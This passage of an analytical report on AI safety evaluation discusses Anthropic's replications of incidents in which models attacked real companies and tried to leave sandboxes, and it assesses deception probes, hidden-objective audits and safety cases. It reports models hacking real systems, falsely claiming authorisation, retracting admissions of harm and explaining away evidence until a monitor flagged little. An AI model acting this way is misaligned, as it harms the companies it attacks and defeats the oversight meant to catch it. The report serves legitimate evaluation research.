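In the hacking exercise, with 150 runs, the gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is far too large to be chance, but the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be chance. The worst models also differ between the two columns. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all the company's other production models in every replication, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. If a score from one simulation doesn't hold in another, it would be rash to assume that it holds in real use.

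Anthropic's main reason for caution is that models in these tests are correct when they conclude they are in a simulation. In every harmful run that the researchers reviewed, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people were bots or actors.

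Suppose Mythos 5 took the replication for a simulation in 90 per cent of runs and did harm only in those runs. By the formula, if it made the same judgement in 10 per cent of comparable real situations, it would do harm in about 9 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent of runs in the replication. If it made that judgement in 80 per cent of them, it would do harm in about 73 per cent. Nobody has measured how often it mistakes such real situations for simulations. There is reason to fear that it does so often, because in the original incident it kept calling the real internet a simulation for most of a run of about 1,880 actions.

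The 82 per cent figure is also hard to apply to real use because the auditor pushed the models towards misbehaviour, and because Anthropic doesn't know how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. Anthropic thinks such misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves. The newer models were less likely to decide that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do severe harm when they decided that they were.

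A third replication imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face, with the technical steps made easy so that it tested willingness more than skill. None of the production models attacked. Anthropic also ran a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, and that version attacked in 38 per cent of runs. This makes the null result more informative, because it shows that the simulation could register an attack by a willing model.

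### More realistic tests

Anthropic's checks before release missed all this partly because they never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company has added such exercises and is adapting its evaluations to include runs of thousands of turns and several agents working together. These changes address a gap in coverage and would be worth making even if no model ever noticed it was being tested.

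Making tests more realistic is less promising as a cure for evaluation awareness. The auditor's simulated people sometimes wrote like an AI model, because an AI model wrote their messages, and a model under test could reasonably conclude that it was in a simulation. Better writing would help with that. But the July incidents took place on the actual internet, and Mythos 5 still wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. The evidence was therefore good enough to show that the systems were real, but the model explained it away during its task. Anthropic suspects that training contributes, since many training environments are simulations and the model is often right to guess that it is in one.

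Realism also works against containment. A test connected to real companies will be convincing, and it can hurt them.

A tester can instead run the same task with signs of testing and with signs of real use, and look for a difference in behaviour. The signs only need to shift the system's belief enough to reveal any change, not fool it completely. For a model like Mythos 5, whose conduct changed only when the evidence was unambiguous, the tester would have to try strong signs as well as weak ones. Regulators took a related step with cars. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, EPA told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

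### Unannounced measurement in the field

The road tests of Volkswagen's cars are the best argument for measuring systems where people use them, without warning. The instruments travelled with the car, so the software could not detect a laboratory test, and the researchers didn't need to understand the software or even suspect it. Field studies can also be fairly small. A later analysis covered 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres, and ICCT (2014) described it as the most comprehensive published up to then on the latest generation of these cars. Third parties supplied its European data, so the cars were not a random sample.

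Small samples worked because a dirty car pollutes on every trip. An AI agent that does something terrible once in 100,000 tasks would have only about a 3 per cent chance of doing it during 3,000 inspected tasks, and if it did, the inspection would find the failure only after it had done real harm. Field measurement is therefore better suited to frequent failures that people can undo, such as mistaken refunds, than to rare disasters.

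Access is another obstacle. Researchers could test a Volkswagen by driving it without the company's help, and they can send ordinary-looking requests to a chatbot from an ordinary account. But they can't see what an agent does inside a customer's systems unless the developer or the customer lets them. The developer and the customer also decide which records to share, and either may have reasons to prefer the favorable ones.

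### Comparing test records with deployment records

Developers who hold records from both tests and real use can compare them directly as part of monitoring after release, starting with the tasks. If one real run in twenty lasts more than ten hours and no test run does, the tests don't cover that use, whatever the scores were.

A developer can compare how often an agent does something in tests and in real use, choosing a behaviour common enough to count. Suppose an agent asks permission before deleting files in 98 of 100 test tasks but in only 80 of 100 real ones. To find the cause, the developer could rerun the 100 real tasks inside the sandbox. If the agent again asks in about 80, the real tasks were probably different from the test tasks, and adding them to the test would fix the problem. If it goes back to asking in 98, the sandbox either leaves out something that affects the behaviour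 or lets the agent tell that it is being tested. The developer can then add signs of real use to the same tasks, one at a time, and see which changes the behaviour.

Such a comparison works only if the tool that counts the behaviour is unaffected by the model's view of its situation. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the same monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

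## Can evidence show that a model has no hidden objective?

Comparing test records with deployment records can reveal that a model behaves worse in real use, but only after it has started to do so. Before release, people want to know that the model has no hidden objective, which is a goal it pursues when it can and conceals from its testers. Nobody has a list of the places in a neural network where a goal might be, so the evidence has to come from the model's behaviour, the numbers inside it, or what it says about itself.

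### The identical-record argument

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behaviour in tests cannot establish the absence of a hidden objective, however good the tests are. A model with no hidden objective and a model that suppresses one during every test would produce the same results. Those results therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, which means they give a tester no reason to prefer either explanation, and more tests of the same kind would not change the ratio.

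Volkswagen's software had a similar effect in the laboratory, and researchers got around it by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no equivalent of these road measurements, because nearly every run before release is a test.

Seth and Sankarapu restrict the argument to a few claims with serious consequences, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive strategically. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for claims that break down into measurable parts, such as limits on demographic bias, robustness to specified inputs or a narrow ability. Their best example is Singapore's AI Verify, a toolkit that tests systems against metrics fixed in advance. They also concede that methods for reading a model's internals are too immature to settle the harder claims on their own.

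### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

A safety claim is called fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may still be true. If a developer cites 10,000 clean test conversations to show that a model has no hidden objective, the claim is fragile because the conversations are evidence only of how the model behaved. If the developer also keeps the conversations private, the claim is fragile for a second reason, because an independent party cannot reproduce the check.

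The audit gap is the difference between the access to a model that a law or standard's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent evaluators routinely get. The scale of access starts with sending prompts, then adds documents, partial access to the model's internals, and full access to its weights (the numerical parameters) and training data. The top level is verification by a state with legal powers. A law or standard is rated green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if a special arrangement could provide it, and red if evaluators do not have the necessary access at any scale.

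Seth and Sankarapu's inventory has 21 rows, covering 17 instruments from 13 jurisdictions and four others for comparison. Sixteen rows are amber and three are red, although the accompanying text gives the number of red rows as four. Singapore's row is part green and part amber, and the row for a United Nations resolution has no colour. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

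The colours also depend heavily on judgement. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish reports on how they assess catastrophic risk, and it accepts those reports as evidence. Reading them requires access only to documents, so by the definition the gap should be small. But Seth and Sankarapu colour the law red because they think such a report implies claims that outsiders cannot verify, including that the model has no hidden objectives. The European Union's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models are coded for the same level of access but coloured amber. The inventory is reasonable evidence that governments ask for assurances without requiring evidence that could show whether those assurances are true, but it doesn't measure the gap in any particular law.

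### When hiding is imperfect

The argument that a model with a hidden objective could produce the same record as a model without one assumes perfect concealment. By the rule of three, 300 independent tests with no sign of a hidden objective would be good evidence against one that was detectable in 1 per cent of tests.

A tester doesn't know how well a concealing model would hide. Let q be the probability that a model with a hidden objective would conceal it perfectly, and let h be the chance per test that it would slip if its concealment were imperfect. If a model without a hidden objective always produces a clean record, the likelihood ratio after n clean tests is:

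q + (1 − q)(1 − h)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the ratio approaches q. If q is 0.2, clean tests can reduce the odds of a hidden objective by at most a factor of five. The identical-record argument is the case where q is 1. For any lower q, behavioural tests provide some evidence that there is no hidden objective, but q limits how strong that evidence can be, however many tests of the same kind are run.

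Nobody has measured q for a real model, but researchers have studied how easily auditors find behaviours that models hide imperfectly. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or holding secret geopolitical loyalties, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

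The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. This tool used another AI model to write many varied fragments of text, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would accuse a clean model. If it never did, a failed search with this tool would have a likelihood ratio of 0.42 and would lower a 10 per cent suspicion to about 4.5 per cent.

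These models were also easier to audit than a model that hid its behaviour thoroughly would be. The researchers had trained them to deny flattering people but not to stop doing it, so the agent could often see the flattery in ordinary answers. The agent's success also depended on the training method. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confession.

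It can also be hard for a model to pursue an objective while hiding it. A model that can't tell tests from real use has to suppress its objective everywhere to be sure of escaping detection, and then the objective does little harm. If it acts on a guess, it will sometimes guess wrong and reveal the objective during a test. This makes a perfect test record harder to maintain, but such a record still doesn't guarantee that a model has no hidden objective. A model could wait for an opportunity that testers can't imitate, and evaluation awareness would make waiting easier.

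### How a linear probe works

If behaviour can't rule out a concealed objective, the model's internals might. As a language model processes text, it computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one such list. It multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

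score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Researchers fit a probe's weights to examples labelled "honest" or "deceptive", without changing the model. If the probe then sorts new examples correctly, the model's activations contain information associated with deception. But that information may concern something that merely tends to accompany deception, such as a style of writing.

The best-known result comes from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses in realistic concealment scenarios, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained it on activations from factual statements that followed an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. It judged each reply by the average score of its tokens. The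 threshold was meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers to everyday instructions.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary answers, instead of from one average score per answer. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive responses, down from at least 96 per cent.

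### Lies that a model learned in training

Most studies of lie detectors instruct a model to lie, whereas a model with a hidden objective would probably have acquired it in training. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English. They trained one to believe that its user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine endings. When asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and then did so.

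The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | What it reads | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations as the model answers that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
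| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The rebuilt probe did little better than guessing on trained lies, but when given one lie and one honest reply, it still scored the lie higher about 75 per cent of the time. Much of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary answers.

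An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82. It had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only runs in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Such selection is hard to avoid. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and finding out what it believes is itself a form of lie detection. Unlike engineers, who can test a force gauge with a known weight, researchers can test a lie detector only on lies that some other method has already exposed, which may make hidden lies look easier to catch than they are.

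Tests can also make a lie detector look worse than it is. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said, so a detector that failed on one of them may have failed because the model wasn't lying.

Other results suggest that probes can improve. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters but were 70 to 80 per cent accurate on models above 7 billion, and over 90 per cent on versions trained to reason. Cooney and colleagues also found, across 31 models, that detectors worked better on more capable ones, though only for lies the models were told to tell. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that nearly perfect probes failed when the writing style changed, and that training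 them on varied styles restored most of their accuracy, even on styles left out of the training.

That remedy depends on knowing what to vary. Researchers can rewrite a lie in twenty styles, but they have no examples of a capable model concealing an objective that nobody planted. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that giving a probe access to more of a model's layers did not always help it detect kinds of lies missing from the probe's training data.

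### What an alarm means when deception is rare

Even at its original error rates, the probe would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose it reads a million replies, of which 1 in 10,000 is deceptive. At 95 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it catches 95 of the 100 deceptive replies but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, about 1 per cent, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 honest replies.

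The alarms are still useful, because the developer can investigate about 10,000 replies instead of all million. If a second probe had the same accuracy and made independent mistakes, a reply that both flagged would have a 47 per cent chance of being deceptive. But two probes trained on similar examples may well make the same mistakes on replies with odd phrasing.

Counting alarms doesn't establish that a model never deceives anyone, so somebody has to investigate the individual alarms. A wholly honest model would set off the probe on 1 per cent of its replies, and a model that deceived in 1 reply in 10,000 would set it off on 1.0094 per cent. A developer would need about seven million replies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and would also have to know the probe's false-alarm rate to within one part in a hundred. That rate can change with the topic or style of the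 replies.

### The auditing game

A probe for deception tests for one symptom of a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues tested a broader search in 2025 with a blind auditing game, in which teams examined a model without knowing what the organisers had planted. According to Cooney and colleagues, the model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to please reward models (the automatic scorers that developers use in training) and to refuse to admit it. It also exploited scorer biases that had been left out of its training, which is good evidence that it had acquired a goal rather than just a set of habits.

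In Goyal and colleagues' summary of the game, a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only send prompts did not. Seth and Sankarapu credit the successful teams' interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a model's internal numbers represent. The comparison can't show whether the tools or the training data made the difference, because the team that failed had neither the weights nor the data. Its failure illustrates the identical-record problem, since the team questioned a model that had a hidden objective and did not find it.

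Other evidence is less favorable to the tools. Sparse autoencoders, a prominent kind, rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features that researchers hope to interpret individually. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and one in which they compared poorly even with random baselines.

In the AuditBench experiments, sparse autoencoders gave the agent little help with any type of model. A tool that altered the target's activations to push it towards honesty reduced the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. On some of the easier models, tools that used the target's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that part of the problem was the agent, which sometimes neglected a tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from accurate clues.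 A skilled person might do better with the same tools.

These results complicate the case made by Seth and Sankarapu, who cite AuditBench as one sign that auditing with internal access is becoming practical. AuditBench's three best tools used only prompts and outputs. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence. A 58 per cent success rate on planted behaviours is far below that standard, but it shows that behavioural searches can find behaviours that models deny.

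They propose a trial in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a linear probe, an experiment that replaces some activations to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would reproduce the results inside a sealed computing environment. The probe would have to rank a positive example above a negative one at least 95 per cent of the time, a floor based on the 2025 deception results. The experiments on trained lies show that a probe can do very well on one kind of example and much worse on another, so passing would be weak evidence unless the evaluator chose hard examples.

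The trial would also be limited to claims that a set of test cases can settle, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Test cases can't settle the claim that a model has no hidden objective, so the proposal could improve the evidence for narrower claims without resolving the one that motivated it.

The identical-record argument still partly applies when evaluators read a model's internals. If training had shaped a model's activations so that the probe scored its lies as honest, the probe's record would match that of an honest model. Concealment is less likely to succeed when a model must evade more instruments, but Cooney and colleagues did not test models trained to evade their detectors.

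### What a model says about itself

Asking a model about its objectives takes little effort and sometimes works. Many of the AuditBench models readily admitted their planted behaviour before they were trained not to confess. A confession still needs checking, because honest models can confess falsely. Cooney and colleagues filtered such cases out of their probe's training data. A denial is weaker evidence, since both an honest model and a concealing one would deny having a hidden objective.

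In July 2026 Anthropic said that when Claude attacked real companies, it appeared to have believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude repeatedly described the targets that way. In September Anthropic conceded that it had put the claim too strongly and should not have inferred so much about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. By then it had reread the reasoning, asked the models follow-up questions, restarted them from edited transcripts and examined their activations.

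The closer reading showed that the models' stated conclusions poorly reflected the evidence in front of them. The internal research model labelled 31 per cent of its observations as signs of the real internet, while a separate copy that saw them one at a time labelled 66 per cent that way. In five places, Mythos 5 responded to signs that its situation was real by noting that its next step would work either way. It was not considering a harmful action in any of them, so they are only weak evidence that whether the situation was real mattered little to what it did.

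Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions depended on when and how the researchers asked. Soon after it committed to uploading its malicious package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 per cent of answers. About 180 actions later, the figure was around 15 per cent. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent. These contradictory answers can't all have been honest reports of one belief, but the contradictions don't show which were honest.

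In 75 per cent of its answers, Opus 4.7 told the researchers that it was authorised to enter the real company's system. When they then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The second question was leading, so the concession may have had as much to do with the wording as with anything the model had believed during the attack.

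Restarting a model from an edited transcript can test the model's explanation of its behavior without relying on its honesty. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, as it said, evidence against that belief should have reduced the attacks. The best reason to doubt this explanation is that, in the restarts described earlier, such evidence changed what the model wrote but had little effect on what it did until the evidence became unmistakable.

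The research model's explanation had better support, because the model rarely decided to stop when the company's name was real and never did when the researchers replaced it with a fictional one. When the instructions offered a way to abandon the task without penalty, the model also did so in every restart from the point where its target had shut down. The lack of a way out may therefore have contributed to the attack, along with the mistaken belief.

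However, inserting any text at all may have changed the research model's behaviour somewhat. When the researchers began its reasoning with a neutral statement, it stopped in 14 per cent of restarts, more than twice as often as when they edited nothing.

The examination of activations gave the weakest results. One tool describes activations in ordinary language. For 234 actions, Mythos 5's output explicitly described its environment as simulated, but for 44 of these (19 per cent) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. To interpret this figure, a reader would need to know how often the tool gives the same indication when the internet really is simulated.

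A second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2 per cent in a comparison set. The language tool also described 4 per cent of Mythos 5's reassuring answers as rationalisations. Anthropic's innocent explanation is that the model was writing an argument for being in a simulation and the tool described that argument. The company considers the activation results inconclusive on their own.

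Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but that experience did not prevent the mistake in July. The restarts deserve more weight as evidence of what caused an attack, because they change a possible cause and measure what the model then does.

Anthropic also reports that it found no evidence in these incidents of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. The transcripts give this some support, because they show the models working on their exercises for many hours without trying to hide what they did. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the same methods would have exposed a concealed goal. Anthropic could test this by planting such a goal in some copies of a model, running all the copies through a simulated version of the exercise, and giving the transcripts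 to investigators who do not know which copies have it.

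## When is the whole body of evidence adequate?

Every method of looking for a hidden objective leaves some doubt, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. The developer may have test scores, red-team reports, design documents, logs and readings of the model's internals, some reassuring and some not. It needs a way to combine this evidence and a standard for how much is enough.

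### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries bring such material together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method to 1965, when the British nuclear industry formally introduced it. Engineers start with one broad claim and divide it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. In the definition Lee and colleagues use, the argument is the rule that connects the evidence and the smaller claims to the broad one.

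For the packing arm, the broad claim might be that the moving arm will not touch an adult working at the station. Three smaller claims would support it: the light curtain detects anyone who crosses it, the arm then stops within 0.5 seconds, and nobody can reach the arm except through the curtain. The evidence would be detection tests, timed stops and an inspection of the fence. The argument connecting these to the broad claim is that the curtain is far enough from the arm that a person needs at least 0.5 seconds to reach it. Without this argument, the three records would not show that the arm is safe, even if they were accurate.

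AI safety cases sometimes leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues cite a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. If the evidence is that the system failed a hacking test, the reader has to guess why it should also fail at other tasks.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a safety case must state its scope and be about outcomes. "We tested the model with the best available methods" describes a process, and the outcome could still be bad. The paper also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Usually the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides.

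### How much evidence the stakes require

A safety case has to show that a risk is acceptable, but proposals differ greatly on what counts as acceptable. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the period of use as an example of an acceptable risk, and recommend lower limits for worse harms.

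A simple calculation shows how a limit can follow from the stakes. Let U be the probability that the system is unsafe, B the benefit of using a safe system, and H the harm from using an unsafe one. Using the system does more good than harm on average if:

(1 − U) × B > U × H

Rearranging gives a limit on the odds that the system is unsafe:

U / (1 − U) < B / H

Suppose the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit. The odds that the system is unsafe must then be below 1 to 1,000. If people gave it a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe before the tests, the odds started at 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of the evidence therefore has to be no higher than:

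τ = (1/1,000) / (1/9) = 0.009

The evidence has to reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 111. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1 per cent of trials and a safe one on 0.05 per cent, the earlier sample-size formula requires about 9,400 trials without a failure. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Required cut in the odds | Clean trials needed |
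|---|---|---|
| None | 111-fold | 9,400 |
| Prior odds of 1 to 1 | 1,000-fold | 13,800 |
| Prior odds of 1 to 99 | 10-fold | 4,600 |
| Harm 100 times the benefit | 11-fold | 4,800 |
| Harm 10,000 times the benefit | 1,111-fold | 14,000 |
| Failure rates of 0.01% and 0.005% | 111-fold | 94,200 |
| Failure rates of 0.1% and 0.01% | 111-fold | 5,200 |
| Failure rates of 0.1% and 0.09% | 111-fold | 47,100 |

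Making the harm ten times worse adds only about 4,600 trials, because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of the harm. The failure rates affect that number far more (see the section on sample size).

The calculation also limits how much doubt about the test is tolerable. Suppose there is a chance q that an unsafe system would pass every trial, because it conceals its objective or because the recorder is broken. As the previous section showed, the likelihood ratio then can't fall below q, however many trials are run. To reach 0.009, q has to be below 0.9 per cent, so the tester has to be more than 99 per cent sure that the test could expose an unsafe system.

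The same rule requires very little evidence when the harms are less serious. If a refund agent's mistakes would cost five times what the agent saves, the odds need to be below 1 to 5. They are already 1 to 9, so a company could reasonably start using the agent and monitor the results.

The inputs are judgements, and a developer may choose ones that suit it. Changing the prior odds from 1:9 to 1:99 halves the amount of testing required. The formula also weighs benefits against harms as if the same people received both, but the developer may get much of the benefit while the public bears most of the harm.

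For this reason, Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI companies choosing the tolerable risk themselves. They follow Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should estimate the risks and let others decide which are acceptable. He did recommend a limit for nuclear power, of about 100 deaths a year per million people, but elected representatives and regulators played a large part in setting the thresholds the United States adopted. An AI developer can at least publish its inputs, so a regulator who thinks the harm is 10,000 times the benefit can redo the calculation.

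When the acceptable rate of disasters is very low, the case for safety has to rest mostly on the design argument. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1 in 10 million per year from operating experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without a disaster. Even a million copies of the system would need 30 years, and their results would not be independent.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

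Developers rarely rely on one kind of test. If the results are independent, a developer can multiply their likelihood ratios to find their combined effect on the odds. Two failed campaigns by the skilled red team from the section on sample size, each with a ratio of 1/9, cut the odds 81-fold, slightly less than the 111-fold cut needed in the example. About 630 clean benchmark prompts would make up the difference, so together with the two campaigns they could replace 9,400 prompts.

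Here, two campaigns are independent if, for someone who already knows whether the model is safe, learning that one campaign failed does not raise the probability that the other will fail. Campaigns with different staff and different prompts can still break this condition.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes how a single decision by the model could limit what a whole set of tests shows. A model that realizes it is being tested might adopt one strategy, such as refusing everything suspicious, and follow it in every test. All the results would then reflect that one decision, so together they could provide no more information about the model's safety than the decision does.

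Suppose 5 per cent of unsafe models would follow such a strategy and look exactly like acceptable ones. Three failed campaigns would then reduce the odds that the model is unsafe only about 19-fold, because the correct ratio is 0.05 + 0.95 × (1/9)³, or about 0.051. Multiplying the ratios for the three campaigns would wrongly give a 729-fold reduction. A fourth failed campaign would hardly change the odds, but examining the model's internals might, if the strategy doesn't also hide the evidence there.

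*Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in science, where researchers who use AI may collect many apparent confirmations that all come from the same model, shortcut or contaminated data. It argues that such results are worth a much smaller number of independent ones, and that this effective number levels off as more results arrive. By the formula given earlier for families of prompts, if every pair of results has a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones.

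Results that look separate can also share a fault in the test equipment. Irregular, which provided the environments where Anthropic's models reached the internet, was a testing partner to several laboratories. Suppose two laboratories each build their own sandbox, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a route to the internet open. Both sandboxes will be open about once in 400 cases. If both laboratories instead use one supplier's template with the same 5 per cent chance of a fault, both will be open about once in 20. A regulator who saw both laboratories report the same reassuring result might take the second as confirmation of the first, although the same mistake could have produced both.

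A reviewer can avoid overcounting related results by listing what they have in common before multiplying their probabilities. Two tests that share a supplier, a scorer or a set of prompts should count as little more than one test until someone has checked the shared part.

Even then, the numbers may be hard to defend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) tried to weigh the evidence in a real safety case this way, asking for each claim whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They reported grades such as "weak confirmation" instead of numbers, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Most of the disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing, which more precise arithmetic would not have settled.

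### The weakest link

Likelihood ratios work best when several pieces of evidence concern one claim. A safety case usually needs several claims to all be true, and strong evidence for one can't compensate for missing evidence about another. If nobody has inspected the fence around the packing arm, timing another thousand stops won't show whether workers can walk around the curtain.

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for this situation. A reviewer lists the kinds of support whose failure would by itself defeat the claim, such as realistic timing or containment, and grades each one absent, weak, moderate or strong. If D is the claim, Rel(D) the list and e(d) the grade of item d, the claim can have no higher grade than:

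L(D) = min e(d), over every d in Rel(D)

If the public record has too little information to grade an item, the reviewer counts that item as absent. Only improving the poorest item can raise the limit, so the rule also shows which item to test next. Singh and colleagues apply the rule to the robot controlled by a vision-language-action model and to the three other examples in the table.

| Test | Claim a reader might draw | Poorest necessary support | Highest grade | What the test can support |
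|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software succeeds in the CARLA simulator | It is safe on city streets | Timing, and transfer to real roads | Weak | It handled the simulated scenarios |
| A detector catches attacks on a water-treatment testbed | It will protect another water plant | Realism of the attacks, and transfer between plants | Weak | It caught the recorded attacks on that testbed |
| A software agent completes tasks in a simulated environment | It can safely use real accounts | Containment when the accounts are real | Absent | It completed tasks with simulated authority |

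Adding a guard can change the list of things a safety claim depends on. If a separate device stops a robot whenever the force gets too high, the claim may depend on the guard's sensors, speed and ability to intervene, rather than on how well the robot's learned controller sees. Those properties of the guard then need their own grades. If the guard uses the same camera as the controller, the camera stays on the list. Singh and colleagues also warn reviewers not to drop an item because its grade is inconvenient.

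The rule gives a ceiling but no probability. It also ignores the number of supports, so a claim with ten strong ones can get the same grade as a claim with two. If each support had a 2 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be at most 4 per cent with two supports, but could be as high as 20 per cent with ten. Singh and colleagues accept that strong grades for every support don't prove that the supports are jointly sufficient.

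### Looking for unanswered doubts

Neither rule helps if the list omits something important, as the designers of the Thule radar omitted the moon. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method addresses this by having people search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. The search succeeds when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

For the packing arm, a reviewer might write that a worker could climb over the fence. The author can respond by measuring the fence's height, building a higher fence, or narrowing the claim to exclude people who climb. The author may also leave the doubt open, but must then estimate the risk, explain it to the decision-maker, and get that person to accept it.

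Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe, because authors tend to notice whatever supports their own case. Their reviewers worked alone before comparing notes, so that one person's list would not limit everyone else's. They also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion.

The weakness of this method is that reviewers stop searching when they run out of ideas or time, and a tired team may stop early. "We found no unanswered doubts" is a null result, so its value depends on how sensitive the search was. Someone could measure that sensitivity the way a laboratory tests a log search, by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find only four out of ten, then their finding no flaws in the real document is weak evidence that it has none.

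### One safety case under review

Google DeepMind's safety case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The company argued that its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming when used inside the company. It argued that a model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. According to the company, tests on substitute tasks showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

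Google DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine required the model to notice that it could finish its task only by changing a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues estimated that about three of the tests were truly distinct. The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model usually failed such tasks, but only weak support to the more important claim that it lacked these abilities where people would use it.

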